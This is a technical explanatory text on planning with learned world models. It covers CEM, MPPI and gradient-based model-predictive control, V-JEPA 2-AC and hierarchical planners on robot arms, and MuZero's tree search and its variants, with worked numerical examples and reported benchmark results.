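Here γ is a number just below 1 that reduces the weight of later steps. The loss is τδ² when δ is positive and (1 − τ)δ² when it is negative, with τ close to 1. A move that makes good progress therefore raises the estimate much more than a wasted move lowers it. This lets the encoder learn about short routes from random wandering, without rewards or expert demonstrations.

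The models were trained on 1,000 random trajectories per environment. In a room divided by a wall with a door, the best ordinary JEPA model succeeded in 55% of trials when the agent took small steps. The value-trained encoder succeeded in 63%, or 71% when the distance from A to B could differ from the distance from B to A. With larger steps, the three success rates were 89%, 94% and 96%. In mazes, they were 54%, 49% and 63%, but with only 80 trials, the improvement from 54% to 63% is about seven mazes. Destrade and colleagues attribute many of the remaining errors to distant goals, for which the training data are sparse and the learning signal is weak. A short-horizon planner needs a value function most when the goal is distant.

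### Cheap objectives and expensive ones

Sommer and Schilling compared latent distance with a learned value function, using the same world model and search method. For TwoRoom goals 100 steps away, the value function raised LeWorldModel's success from 13.3% to 73.0%. On a task where a robot arm had to move a cube, it raised success at the same range from 58.0% to 77.7%, although doing nothing already succeeded 45.3% of the time. But on Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to match a target pose, it reduced success from 80.3% to 63.3% under the stricter standard. A picture of the target pose was already a good objective there, and the learned estimate made the objective less precise.

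For a task like Reacher, specifying the objective takes only one picture. Navigation around obstacles needs an estimate of travel time, but the recordings used to train the world model may be enough to learn this estimate. Pushing objects is harder. On PushT, Li and colleagues tried adding a cost function trained on the simulator's exact state, which a real robot would not have. Success rose only from 40.0% to 52.7% for goals 50 steps away, and from 16.0% to 22.0% for goals 75 steps away. They point to prediction, contact, search and recovery from mistakes as remaining limits.

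All of these tasks have an end state that someone can photograph or measure. An instruction such as "tidy the kitchen without breaking anything" has many acceptable end states, and using a photograph of one as the goal would penalise the others. The photograph would also omit anything that matters along the way, such as whether the robot spilled water and mopped it up. For such tasks, someone has to decide which outcomes are acceptable and turn those decisions into rewards, labels or a trained judge, however accurate the world model is.

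## Searching for action sequences: model-predictive control

Unlike the cart's planner, a robot arm's planner has to find good action sequences without trying them all. The usual arrangement is model-predictive control (MPC), which searches for a short plan, executes the beginning of it, and searches again:

1. Encode the current camera image and the goal image as latent states.
2. Sample a batch of candidate action sequences.
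3. Roll the world model forward through each candidate.
4. Score the predicted outcomes with the objective.
5. Refine the search by sampling again near the candidates that scored well, and repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds.
6. Execute the first action of the resulting plan, or the first few.
7. Observe what happened and return to step 1.

LeCun's proposed architecture uses the same loop. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes its planner as executing only the first step of the best-scoring plan, then planning again from new observations.

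Replanning lets a robot work with an inaccurate model, because each new image replaces the model's prediction of where the last action led. In the reaching test described earlier, V-JEPA 2-AC gave the best score to a movement about half as long as the correct one. If every plan covered half the remaining distance, a hand 10 cm from its target would be 5 cm away after one action, 2.5 cm after two and just over 1 cm after three. The same error would be much more serious for a robot that planned once and then moved without taking new images.

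A planner can start each search from what remains of its last plan. In *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* (2026), the planner keeps the unexecuted steps, fills the newly opened steps at the end with zeros, and restores the full spread of its samples so that it can still find a different plan.

### One round of the cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method (CEM) is the most common way to carry out steps 2 to 5. It keeps a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every number in the plan. A plan of H steps with A numbers per action therefore has H × A means and as many standard deviations. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, set out the algorithm like this:

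1. Set every mean to 0 and every standard deviation to 1.
2. Draw N action sequences from normal distributions with those means and standard deviations.
3. Roll the model forward through each sequence and compute its cost.
4. Keep the K sequences with the lowest cost, often called the elites.
5. Replace μ with the average of the elites and σ with their standard deviation.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until J rounds are complete, then return μ as the plan.

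The planner used N = 300, K = 10 and J = 30 for navigation and block-pushing tasks, so it evaluated 9,000 candidates for each plan.

A small example shows one round. A point stands at 0, its goal is 3, and the model predicts that the next state is z + a. The planner looks two steps ahead and scores the distance from the goal at the end. Before the search, the mean plan is (0, 0), which leaves the point 3 away. Suppose the planner draws six pairs and keeps two:

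| Sampled actions | Predicted end | Distance from goal | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.9) | 1.1 | 1.9 | no |
| (1.1, 0.4) | 1.5 | 1.5 | yes |
| (−0.5, 0.3) | −0.2 | 3.2 | no |
| (0.8, 1.2) | 2.0 | 1.0 | yes |
| (−1.0, −0.4) | −1.4 | 4.4 | no |
| (0.1, −0.7) | −0.6 | 3.6 | no |

The two elites average to (0.95, 0.8). This plan ends at 1.75, so one round cuts the predicted error from 3 to 1.25. No candidate came closer to the goal than 1.0, but the next round will draw its samples around (0.95, 0.8) and can get closer.

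The standard deviations have also shrunk, from 1 to about 0.21 for the first action and 0.57 for the second. In the next round, a sample has to land about two standard deviations above the average to reach the goal, which happens roughly one time in fifty. If the spread shrinks too quickly, the search converges before it finds a good plan. This is one reason to draw hundreds of samples and keep more than two.

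The average of good plans isn't always a good plan. Here, (0.8, 1.2) would have left the point closer to its goal than the average did. If half the elites pass to the left of a pillar and half to the right, their average runs into the pillar. CEM usually escapes this problem because later rounds tend to settle on one side.

### MPPI and gradient-based planning

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which Terver and colleagues treat as a variant of CEM, draws candidates in the same way but discards none of them. Each candidate i counts towards the new average with a weight that depends on its cost Cᵢ:

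wᵢ = exp(−Cᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(−Cⱼ/λ)

The temperature λ controls how strongly the planner favours better-scoring candidates. With λ = 1, the six pairs above average to about (0.66, 0.80), which leaves an error of 1.55. This is worse than CEM's 1.25 because the three candidates that moved away from the goal still have weight in the average. With λ = 0.2, the best-scoring pair dominates the average and the error is 1.05.

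CEM and MPPI need only the model's predictions, so anyone who can query an action-conditioned model can plan with it. Gradient-based planning also needs access to the model's internals. It differentiates the cost through the whole rollout to find out how a small change in each action would change the score, and then adjusts the actions:

a ← a − η ∂C/∂a

Here η is the step size. For the point at 0, we use the squared distance C = (a₁ + a₂ − 3)² as the cost. At (0, 0), the slope is −6 with respect to each action, so a step with η = 0.1 gives (0.6, 0.6) and an error of 1.8. The next step reduces the error to 1.08. These steps needed only one candidate, while CEM needed six.

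This is efficient because the example's cost is a smooth bowl with its lowest point at the goal. If a wall were in the way, following the slope would move the point up to the wall, where it would get stuck. The gradient planner that Terver and colleagues tested adds a little random noise after each of its 500 steps to help it escape such traps.

### Which search works best

Terver and colleagues compared four search methods while keeping the world model fixed: CEM, plain gradient descent, Adam (a gradient method that adapts its step sizes), and Nevergrad (a library that selects a search method automatically). In these tests, Nevergrad always selected a method related to CEM that explores more widely and converges more slowly. The table gives success rates for planners that use DINO-WM as the world model and minimize the L2 (straight-line) distance between latent states.

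| Task | CEM | Nevergrad | Adam | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation | 81.6% | 54.2% | 14.8% | 14.5% |
| Two rooms with a door (Wall) | 64.1% | 25.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| PushT | 66.0% | 47.6% | 8.0% | 8.1% |
| Metaworld, reach a point | 44.8% | 28.1% | 62.0% | 62.2% |
| Metaworld, reach past a wall | 35.1% | 27.9% | 49.9% | 50.0% |
| Robocasa, reach an object | 19.1% | 25.8% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
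| Robocasa, place an object | 21.7% | 27.1% | 21.5% | 21.9% |

Gradient descent failed on Wall in two typical ways. The agent either pressed against the wall without getting through the door or, if it started near the edge of the image, moved to the edge and stayed there because the cost function had a local minimum there. On the maze, Wall and PushT tasks, the planner also executed its whole plan of 30 moves without replanning, so it could not correct a bad plan partway through.

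Metaworld and Robocasa simulate robot arms. Terver and colleagues attribute the gradient methods' good results on Metaworld to a smooth cost and to goals that the arm can approach directly. But the advantage depended on the model. With the team's own improved world model, CEM reached 58.2% on the simpler Metaworld task and the gradient methods reached 55.3%. The Robocasa figures have standard deviations of up to 17 points, so they are weak evidence on whether Nevergrad is better than CEM.

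Terver and colleagues found that CEM was the best method overall, but its success was very sensitive to its settings, which they chose after a careful search. Nevergrad needed no tuning and did about as well as CEM on Robocasa and on recordings of real robot arms. They recommend Nevergrad for a new task where tuning CEM would take a lot of work.

Other comparisons rank the sampling methods differently. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) replaced CEM with iCEM, a modified version that returns the best-scoring sequence found in any round. Full successes on 96 PushT episodes rose from 62 to 71 with DINO-WM, and from 68 to 78 with a model that Terver and colleagues released. In *Skill-JEPA* (2026), however, iCEM and MPPI did worse than CEM on most tasks when each planner was limited to 9,000 model evaluations.

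The differences between planners shrank when *Skill-JEPA* searched over learned skills instead of raw actions. On a two-room task, the gap between the best and worst planners fell from 40 points to 17. The simplest method, which draws one set of samples and picks the best without refining it, reached 94% on that task for goals 80 steps away. The search method matters less when the initial candidates are sensible. More search can even hurt performance, since it also finds more sequences that score well only because the model is wrong.

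In the tests by Terver and colleagues, the search made a bigger difference than the model's design. With CEM as the planner, their improved model raised success on Wall from 64.1% to 78.8%, whereas replacing CEM with gradient descent reduced it almost to zero. DINO's still-image encoders gave better plans than V-JEPA's video encoders, probably because they separate objects more sharply. The predictor also needed at least two past frames, since a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving.

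Larger models improved planning on the real-robot recordings but not in the simulators, possibly because a larger latent space makes planning harder. In one Metaworld example, moving towards the goal changed the latent distance about ten times less, proportionally, with the large encoder than with the small one, so good and bad plans got more similar scores.

### Robot arms in two laboratories

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC with CEM on real robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data. Each robot had one uncalibrated, low-resolution camera. CEM searched for actions that minimized the sum of absolute differences between the predicted features and the goal image's features. The robot executed only the first action before planning again.

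Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Octo, a robot-control policy already trained on about 800,000 robot recordings. They trained Octo further to imitate recorded actions given a goal image, using the entire dataset from which V-JEPA 2-AC's roughly 23,000 recordings came. Each laboratory ran ten trials per task.

| Task | Octo, lab 1 | Octo, lab 2 | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 1 | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 |
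|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 20% | 10% | 70% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 0% | 30% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 20% | 10% | 90% | 60% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 20% | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 10% | 80% | 50% |

V-JEPA 2-AC matched or beat Octo on every task, but small differences mean little because each trial is worth ten points. The two nearly tied on moving a held box. The cup results are more convincing because the gap is large and appears in both laboratories.

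Grasping a box succeeded least often, averaging 25%. The robot can grasp a box in many ways, but the planner has to control the gripper precisely to open the fingers wide enough to fit around it. Picking up and placing a box succeeded 65% of the time, even though it includes a grasp. The extra goal images in pick-and-place may have made the grasp easier.

For pick-and-place, people gave the robot three images in order: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The planner worked towards the first for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four, switching automatically. In the second laboratory, the search looked only one step ahead, drawing 800 samples in each of ten rounds and taking 16 seconds to choose each action. People therefore did most of the long-range planning by supplying the images.

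Terver and colleagues later found a bug in the code behind these results. The two-step rollout loss should compare the model's second prediction with frame 3, but the code compared it with frame 2. This loss therefore trained the predictor to repeat a frame instead of predicting the next one. They fixed the bug, retrained the model and scored its planned actions against recordings of a real arm. The corrected model scored much higher than the published one.

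The design may therefore work better than the robot trials showed, but only new trials could confirm that. Pictures decoded from the faulty model's rollouts looked about as good as those from the corrected model, so inspecting them would not have revealed the problem.

### Why long horizons are hard

A planner that looked further ahead might not need the extra images. However, errors can build up along a rollout, and Terver and colleagues derive a limit on how large they can get. Let δ be the largest error the model makes in one step from a true latent state, and let Λ be the largest factor by which one step can magnify an error already present. After H steps, the error is at most

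δ (Λᴴ − 1) / (Λ − 1)

or Hδ if Λ is exactly 1. With δ = 0.01 and Λ = 1, the error after 20 steps is at most 0.2. If each step can magnify errors by 20%, so that Λ = 1.2, the limit is about 1.87. If each step shrinks errors by 20%, the total never exceeds 0.05, however long the rollout.

The formula gives a worst case, and real rollouts can be much more accurate. In Singh's TwoRoom experiment, predictions remained fairly accurate at 75 steps. Training with a rollout loss also limits the build-up of error, but it makes single predictions slightly less accurate because the model has to divide its capacity between true states and predicted ones. Terver and colleagues found that training on two-step rollouts was best in the simulators and six-step rollouts on real-robot data.

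The search also becomes harder as plans get longer. Suppose every action in a plan must fall within a range that a random sample hits one time in ten. A one-step search will find a suitable action almost immediately, but only one random six-step plan in a million will work. Refinement helps if partly correct plans score better than entirely wrong ones, because the planner can then improve them in stages.

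On some tasks, partly correct plans score worse, as they did for the robot that had to move away from its goal to reach the exit. For example, to move a cup from left to right, an arm may first have to go left to pick it up, but a planner with a short horizon sends the empty gripper right because the goal image shows the gripper there.

### Planners that set their own sub-goals

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (April 2026) uses a second world model to produce the intermediate goals that people supplied in the V-JEPA 2-AC trials. The original model predicts the result of each small movement, while the second predicts where a whole series of movements leads. The second model's input is a macro-action, a short list of numbers (four for the robot arm) that summarises the series. A network learns to produce these summaries from the recorded actions.

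Planning then has two levels:

1. The upper planner searches for a sequence of macro-actions whose predicted end is close to the goal image.
2. It passes the first predicted state in that sequence to the lower planner as a sub-goal.
3. The lower planner searches for small movements that lead to the sub-goal.
4. The robot executes the beginning of that plan, and both planners start again from the new image.

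The two models share a latent space, so the lower planner can measure its distance from the sub-goal directly. The upper planner has far fewer steps to predict and fewer numbers to choose. Macro-actions have no physical units, so there is no way to tell in advance which values are sensible. The upper planner therefore bases its sampling range on the values that occurred in training.

This was tested on a real arm with a single image of the finished task. The baseline was an ordinary one-level planner with the same low-level design and training data.

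| Task | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place a cup | 0% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a box | 0% | 60% |
| Open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |

The two pick-and-place tasks had 50 trials each, five for each of ten arrangements. Repeats of an arrangement usually ended the same way, so the 50 trials are only a little more informative than ten. A change from 0% to 70% is still too large to attribute to chance.

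It is also close to the 80% that V-JEPA 2-AC achieved on the cup with three images. However, the set-ups differed, and the new models trained on about 130 hours of recordings, roughly twice as much as V-JEPA 2-AC. The failures came mainly from misjudged depth and near misses, which suggests that the predicted sub-goals leave out some detail needed for a precise grasp.

Hierarchy also helped in simulation, especially for distant goals. On PushT with DINO-WM, success rose from 84% to 89% for goals 25 steps away, from 55% to 78% at 50 steps, and from 17% to 61% at 75 steps. A one-level model enlarged to the same total size still did worse than the two-level one. In mazes with unfamiliar layouts, both planners solved every easy task, but on the hardest tasks the two-level planner succeeded 83% of the time and the one-level planner 44%.

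*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, October 2026) gives each level its own latent space. The bottom level is LeWorldModel. Each higher level takes every other latent state from the level below and learns to predict the next state at this slower pace. All levels train together. The top planner again works towards the final goal and hands its first predicted state down as a sub-goal, but the planner below must now pass its own predictions through the higher level's encoder before comparing them with that sub-goal.

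A separate space lets the higher levels drop details they cannot predict. In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze. Its legs swing back and forth many times while its body crosses a corridor. The higher levels lost most of the information about the legs but kept the robot's position, which is what matters for choosing a route.

A three-level planner raised success on AntMaze from 18% to 73% and used less computation than the one-level planner. It also succeeded nearly twice as often as a version whose three levels shared one latent space, so the separate spaces helped beyond the division into shorter trips. They weren't sufficient by themselves, since a one-level planner that scored its predictions in the third level's space succeeded only 22% of the time.

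The 55-point gain probably overstates what hierarchy would add to a good one-level planner. Every planner in the comparison searched by gradient descent, which did badly in the mazes that Terver and colleagues used. A one-level planner with CEM might have been a stronger baseline. The result does suggest that gradient descent does badly partly because of the cost function it uses, since distances in H-JEPA's higher latent spaces changed more gradually along the corridors and gave the search a usable slope.

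On PushT, two levels matched or beat one, but three performed poorly even with the largest computing budget. Zhang and colleagues think short recordings are the likely cause, because a higher level needs a long stretch of video for each training example. The three-level model could use only 58% as many training transitions as the one-level model, and the four-level model only 14%.

The higher levels also discarded little in the object-manipulation datasets, where the fast and slow parts of the scene move at more similar speeds. On recordings from real robot arms, planning with H-JEPA's hierarchy produced actions closer to the recorded ones after the researchers added an action-recovery loss. No robot executed these plans, so the April planner is stronger evidence that self-chosen sub-goals work on real hardware.

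## Tree search with a learned model: MuZero

CEM works well for a robot arm because the average of two movements is another movement. Chess moves can't be averaged, so planners for games usually search a tree instead. The root of the tree is the current situation, each branch is an action, and each node is the situation that follows. The cart's nine sequences form a complete tree of depth two. A complete tree for chess would be impossibly large, so Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) adds one node at a time and concentrates on the branches that look promising.

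DeepMind's AlphaZero used this search to reach superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), with the exact rules as its model. Its successor, MuZero, learns a model instead. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the rules used to work out the position after a move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero still gets the legal moves in the current position from the game itself. Further down the tree, the search can try illegal moves, but the network soon learns to give them almost no probability because they never occur in the games it trains on.

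### Three learned functions

MuZero has three functions, all neural networks:

- The representation function, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ), turns the observations so far into a latent state. For Go its input is the last eight board positions, and for Atari video games it is the last 32 frames and actions.
- The dynamics function, (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ), takes a latent state and a proposed action and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state.
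- The prediction function, (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ), takes a latent state and returns a probability for each action, p, and a value, v.

Here k is the number of imagined steps. Together, h and g form an action-conditioned model that also predicts rewards, while f provides the policy and value function that guide the planner. Because g returns a single next state, the model cannot directly represent random events such as dice rolls.

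### One simulation

Each simulation adds one node to the tree. For every action at every node, the tree stores the number of visits N, the average value Q that those visits returned, and the prior P, which is the probability that f gave the action. A simulation has three stages:

1. Selection. Starting at the root, take the action with the highest score, move to the node it leads to, and repeat until the chosen action is one that the tree has not tried.
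2. Expansion. Apply g once to get the reward and latent state for that action, apply f once to get the new state's probabilities and value, and add the node.
3. Backup. Return along the path to the root, adding the result to the average value of each action on it and raising each visit count by one.

The score that guides selection is

score(a) = Q(s, a) + P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)) · [c₁ + log((Σ_b N(s, b) + c₂ + 1) / c₂)]

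with c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652. The sum runs over all the actions at the node. The search first rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the tree so far. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus, which is large for actions that the policy considers likely and the search has seldom tried. The logarithm hardly matters in small trees: it adds less than 0.001 to c₁ after 15 visits and about 0.04 after 800.

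Suppose a node has two actions, left and right, and the search has visited it 15 times. The square root of 15 is about 3.87.

| Action | Prior P | Value Q | Visits N | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.7 | 0.4 | 10 | 0.7 × 3.87 / 11 × 1.25 ≈ 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Right | 0.3 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.3 × 3.87 / 6 × 1.25 ≈ 0.24 | 0.84 |

The search goes right, although the policy gave left a higher probability. If this simulation returns a value of 0, the average for right falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and its visit count rises to 6. The score for right is then 0.714 and the score for left is 0.718, so the next simulation goes left.

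In Atari the backup also has to count points scored along the way. For a path of l steps, the result for the first action is

G = r¹ + γr² + … + γˡ⁻¹rˡ + γˡvˡ

where γ is 0.997. If the model predicts a reward of 1 at the first step, nothing at the second and a value of 5 at the new node, G is 1 + 0.994 × 5, or about 5.97. Board games have no points before the end, so there the result is simply the predicted value of the new node. Older versions of MCTS played random moves from each new node to estimate its value. MuZero's value function makes that unnecessary.

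### From visit counts to training targets

After the last simulation, the program chooses its real move using the visit counts at the root. If the root had two moves, left with 10 visits and right with 6, their shares would be 62.5% and 37.5%. In Atari, the program used these shares as probabilities for the first half of training, which kept its play varied. In the last quarter, it first raised the counts to the fourth power, which would give left a probability of 89%.

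The shares are also the training target for the policy. Before the search, f gave left and right probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Training pushes f towards 0.625 and 0.375, so the next search from a similar position starts with a better guess and can use its simulations to improve on that guess.

To train the networks, Schrittwieser and colleagues took stretches of stored games, ran the model forward for five steps through the moves that the program really made, and compared its predictions with what followed:

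L = Σₖ [ℓ_r(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓ_v(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓ_p(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ)] + c‖θ‖²

The three terms in brackets measure errors in the reward, the value and the policy. Here u is the real reward, π is the share of search visits each action received, and z is the value target. In board games, z is the final result. In Atari, it is the discounted sum of the next ten rewards plus the search's estimate of the value of what follows. The last term discourages large network weights θ.

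MuZero's planner is co-trained, because the search supplies the training targets and chooses the moves in the games that the model learns from. Unlike the losses of V-JEPA 2-AC and DINO-WM, MuZero's loss has no term that compares a predicted latent state with the real next state.

### Results in board games and Atari

Schrittwieser and colleagues used 800 simulations per move in the board games. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, where it also evaluated each position with a smaller network.

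In Atari, MuZero ran 50 simulations per decision and played 57 games. Scores were scaled so that 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester. MuZero's median score was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier program, which learned without a model. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 games. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human scored 4,753 points. Rewards are rare in that game, and a program that learns its model from rewards probably has little to learn from until it finds one by chance.

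These Atari scores took 20 billion frames of play per game. A version called MuZero Reanalyze learns more from each frame by rerunning the search on stored games with the latest networks to produce new training targets. With 200 million frames per game, its median score was 731%, against 431% for the best earlier program with the same amount of play.

Extra search helped MuZero much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero kept getting stronger as search time rose from 0.1 to 10 seconds per move, and it kept pace with AlphaZero, which searched with the true rules. In Atari, the gains levelled off at about 100 simulations, and the policy played well with no search at all. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that search helped less in Atari because the learned models were less accurate. It may also be that most Atari games need little planning, which would explain why the policy alone did so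 well.

### What the model leaves out

MuZero's model only has to be right about what matters for choosing actions. The theory behind this idea, value equivalence, starts from the Bellman update, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that may follow it:

(T_π v)(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)]

Here π is a policy and v is any function that assigns values to states. A model is value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if replacing the real r and p in the formula with the model's own never changes the result for any policy and value function in those sets. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that fewer models qualify as the sets grow, until only the true dynamics remain. With small sets, a model can qualify while being wrong about almost everything else.

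Suppose a camera films the cart, and a window in the background shows the weather. If the only reward is for reaching position 2, a model that ignores the window is value equivalent, because rain never changes the reward or the best action. If the owner later wants the cart to come indoors when it rains, the latent state may contain no information about rain, and a new objective could not recover it. V-JEPA 2-AC can work towards a new goal given a picture of it, whereas MuZero has to learn again.

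MuZero's learned model is not a general predictor. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly describes MuZero as a decision-making system and not just a world model. The same training produced its predictor and its planner, so turning the predictor into an agent took no separate work.

MuZero's strength doesn't seem to come from the narrowness of its model, however. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained a version that also had to reconstruct its observations. This version's model was slightly more accurate, and the agent behaved much the same. Evidently, a model that also predicts what the agent will see can support the same kind of search.

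### How far the rollouts can be trusted

*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) analyses MuZero's loss in these terms, using only value functions that are the true values of some policy. A simplified version of the loss sets an upper limit on how far the model is from this kind of equivalence, so a loss of zero would guarantee it. Training never reaches zero loss in practice, and in *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured how far the learned models fall short in two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and in the Atari game Breakout. They trained 20 to 30 agents on each and compared the rewards the model predicted for a series of actions with the rewards those actions earned.

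The predictions were almost exact for one or two steps, but the errors grew with the horizon, even for the agent's own behaviour and even within the five or ten steps on which the model had trained. They were also larger for actions the agent was unlikely to take. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training made very inaccurate predictions for the policies that the same agents learned later. This limits how much a search can discover, because the model may underrate a better way of playing when the search finds one.

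He and colleagues then tested how much the model contributes without the value function and policy. They estimated values from random play inside the model and gave all actions equal probability. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some degree, but far less well than the same search with the true dynamics. When they restored the policy's probabilities, search improved on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

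The policy therefore saves time and also keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues confirmed that the model's prediction errors were smaller along the paths of a guided search than along those of an unguided one. V-JEPA 2-AC's engineers got a similar effect by limiting the size of its movements, but MuZero's restriction comes from its own experience and changes as it gains more.

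In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero with a decoder that turns latent states into pictures, so that they could see the rollouts. They used Go on a 9 × 9 board, Gomoku (a game of getting five stones in a row) and three Atari games. In the board games, the pictures remained accurate for several steps but were blurry by the twentieth. In Atari, small moving objects such as ghosts and balls blurred or disappeared, and rollouts much longer than the five steps used in training drifted from the real game. An ordinary MuZero may keep less visual detail than this one, because training the decoder together with the model encouraged the model to keep it.

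The Gomoku trees also contained impossible positions. In some, a stone was placed on an occupied point, and in others, play continued after a player had won. The pictures of these positions were blurry, but the predicted values still reflected the right winner for about ten steps after the end of the game, so the search could continue past the end and still use the correct result.

Guei and colleagues attribute MuZero's strength to averaging in its search. The search computes a move's value as the mean of many predictions below it in the tree, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel. In Go, averages over 15 or 30 predicted states had much smaller errors than single predictions. In Pong, averaging made no difference because the errors were biased in one direction, although they stayed within a limited range.

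Averaging can't remove an error that all the predictions share, and a search that selects for high scores will tend to visit nodes whose values are too high. Results from larger searches fit this account. With small networks trained using only 16 to 18 simulations per move, more simulations kept improving play in Go and Gomoku, but play in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man got worse once the search reached thousands of simulations. The original MuZero's play in Atari got only slightly worse when Schrittwieser and colleagues used many more simulations than in training.

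### Search during training and search at decision time

MuZero uses search to produce targets for the policy, to choose moves during training, and to choose moves after training. Hamrick and colleagues separated the effects of these uses by switching the full search on and off for each. They used eight tasks, including two Atari games, 9 × 9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and three that involve controlling simulated bodies. They scaled the scores so that 0% is the performance of an untrained policy and 100% is that of the complete MuZero.

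| Where the agent uses full tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere, with targets from one-step lookahead | 46.7% |
| Only for policy targets | 68.5% |
| Only for choosing moves in training | 66.7% |
| For both of these | 90.3% |
| For both, and for choosing moves after training | 100% |

Search helps mostly during training. An agent that trained with search and then played from its policy alone kept about 90% of the full score. Search after training made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a two-jointed pendulum upright. Deep search was rarely necessary, and agents learned reasonable policies with trees only two steps deep, even in Sokoban and Go.

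Hamrick and colleagues also gave trained agents the real simulator in place of the learned model. This raised the median score across tasks by only about two percentage points, so model error was not the main limit on the agents' performance. But the score more than doubled in Ms. Pac-Man, though its simulator also reveals information that a player cannot see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

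Performance collapsed when breadth-first search replaced MCTS, even with the real simulator. Breadth-first search tries every action at one level before going deeper and ignores the policy's probabilities. Since the simulator makes no mistakes, the errors must have come from the value function, which was unreliable for actions the policy would seldom choose.

Search did little to help agents in unfamiliar environments. Agents trained on up to 100 mazes in a simplified Pac-Man did slightly better in new mazes when they searched, but larger searches with the learned model made them worse. Searching with the real simulator helped more, but the agents still did much worse than they would have if they had trained on the new mazes. This suggests that a good model and enough search can't substitute for experience, at least when the policy and value function don't generalise.

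*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in continuous control, using MPPI with a three-step horizon instead of tree search. The experiments started from MR.Q, an agent that chooses actions with a policy and learns a model only to get better latent states. Its model was about as accurate as TD-MPC2's, an agent that benefits from search. Yet adding the same search to MR.Q cut its average score on one group of simulated walking and running tasks from 1.46 to 0.67, on a scale where 1 is the score of an older algorithm.

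The cause lay in how the value function learns. Its update is

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γQ(s′, π(s′)),

which asks for the value of the action that the policy π would take next. Once search chooses the actions, the data no longer show what happens when the agent follows π, and overestimates go uncorrected. Chang and colleagues trained ten value functions and used the lowest estimate each time. With this change and a few adjusted settings, the searching agent scored 1.54 on the same tasks. On another well-known set of control tasks it scored 0.81, slightly below the 0.84 that MR.Q reached without search.

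This mismatch should affect MuZero less, because its policy learns to imitate the search and its value targets come from games played using the search. Neither is true when an engineer adds a search to a policy and value function that are already trained.

### Variants and successors

With very few simulations, visit counts are poor training targets. A full-sized Go board has up to 362 moves, counting the pass, so two simulations leave at least 360 of them with a target of zero, whether they are good or bad. Gumbel MuZero changes the search so that a few simulations still improve the policy. He et al. cite its strong performance in Go after training with as few as two or four simulations per move.

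Two other variants extend MuZero to more kinds of task. Sampled MuZero handles continuous movements by sampling a limited number of actions and searching over those. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) uses it for simulated robot arms. Stochastic MuZero handles chance by splitting each step in two. In backgammon, for example, one node would represent the board after a player's move, and its branches the possible rolls of the dice.

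EfficientZero needs less play than MuZero. It adds a loss that pulls each predicted latent state towards the encoding of the state that actually followed, so the model can learn even when there is no reward. The loss also makes the model less purely value-equivalent and more like the latent predictors used for robot arms. Researchers test such programs on Atari 100k, which allows 400,000 frames in each of 26 games. That is less than two hours of play per game at the console's 60 frames a second, and one fifty-thousandth of what MuZero used.

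EfficientZero V2 (2024) handles continuous as well as discrete actions and takes its value targets from averages over the search. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (July 2025) named it the state of the art on Atari 100k. Later work builds on it, such as ObjectZero in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), which combines its search with a model that represents a scene as separate objects.

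Other work tries to cover many tasks with one model. *One Model for All Tasks* (Pu, Niu et al., 2025) first trained an existing MuZero-style model on eight Atari games together. The model quickly mastered Pong, but its scores in harder games such as Seaquest rose and then collapsed as a growing share of its network stopped responding to input. The paper's replacement, ScaleZero, divides part of the network into "experts" and sends each input to only a few of them, so that learning one game disturbs the others less.

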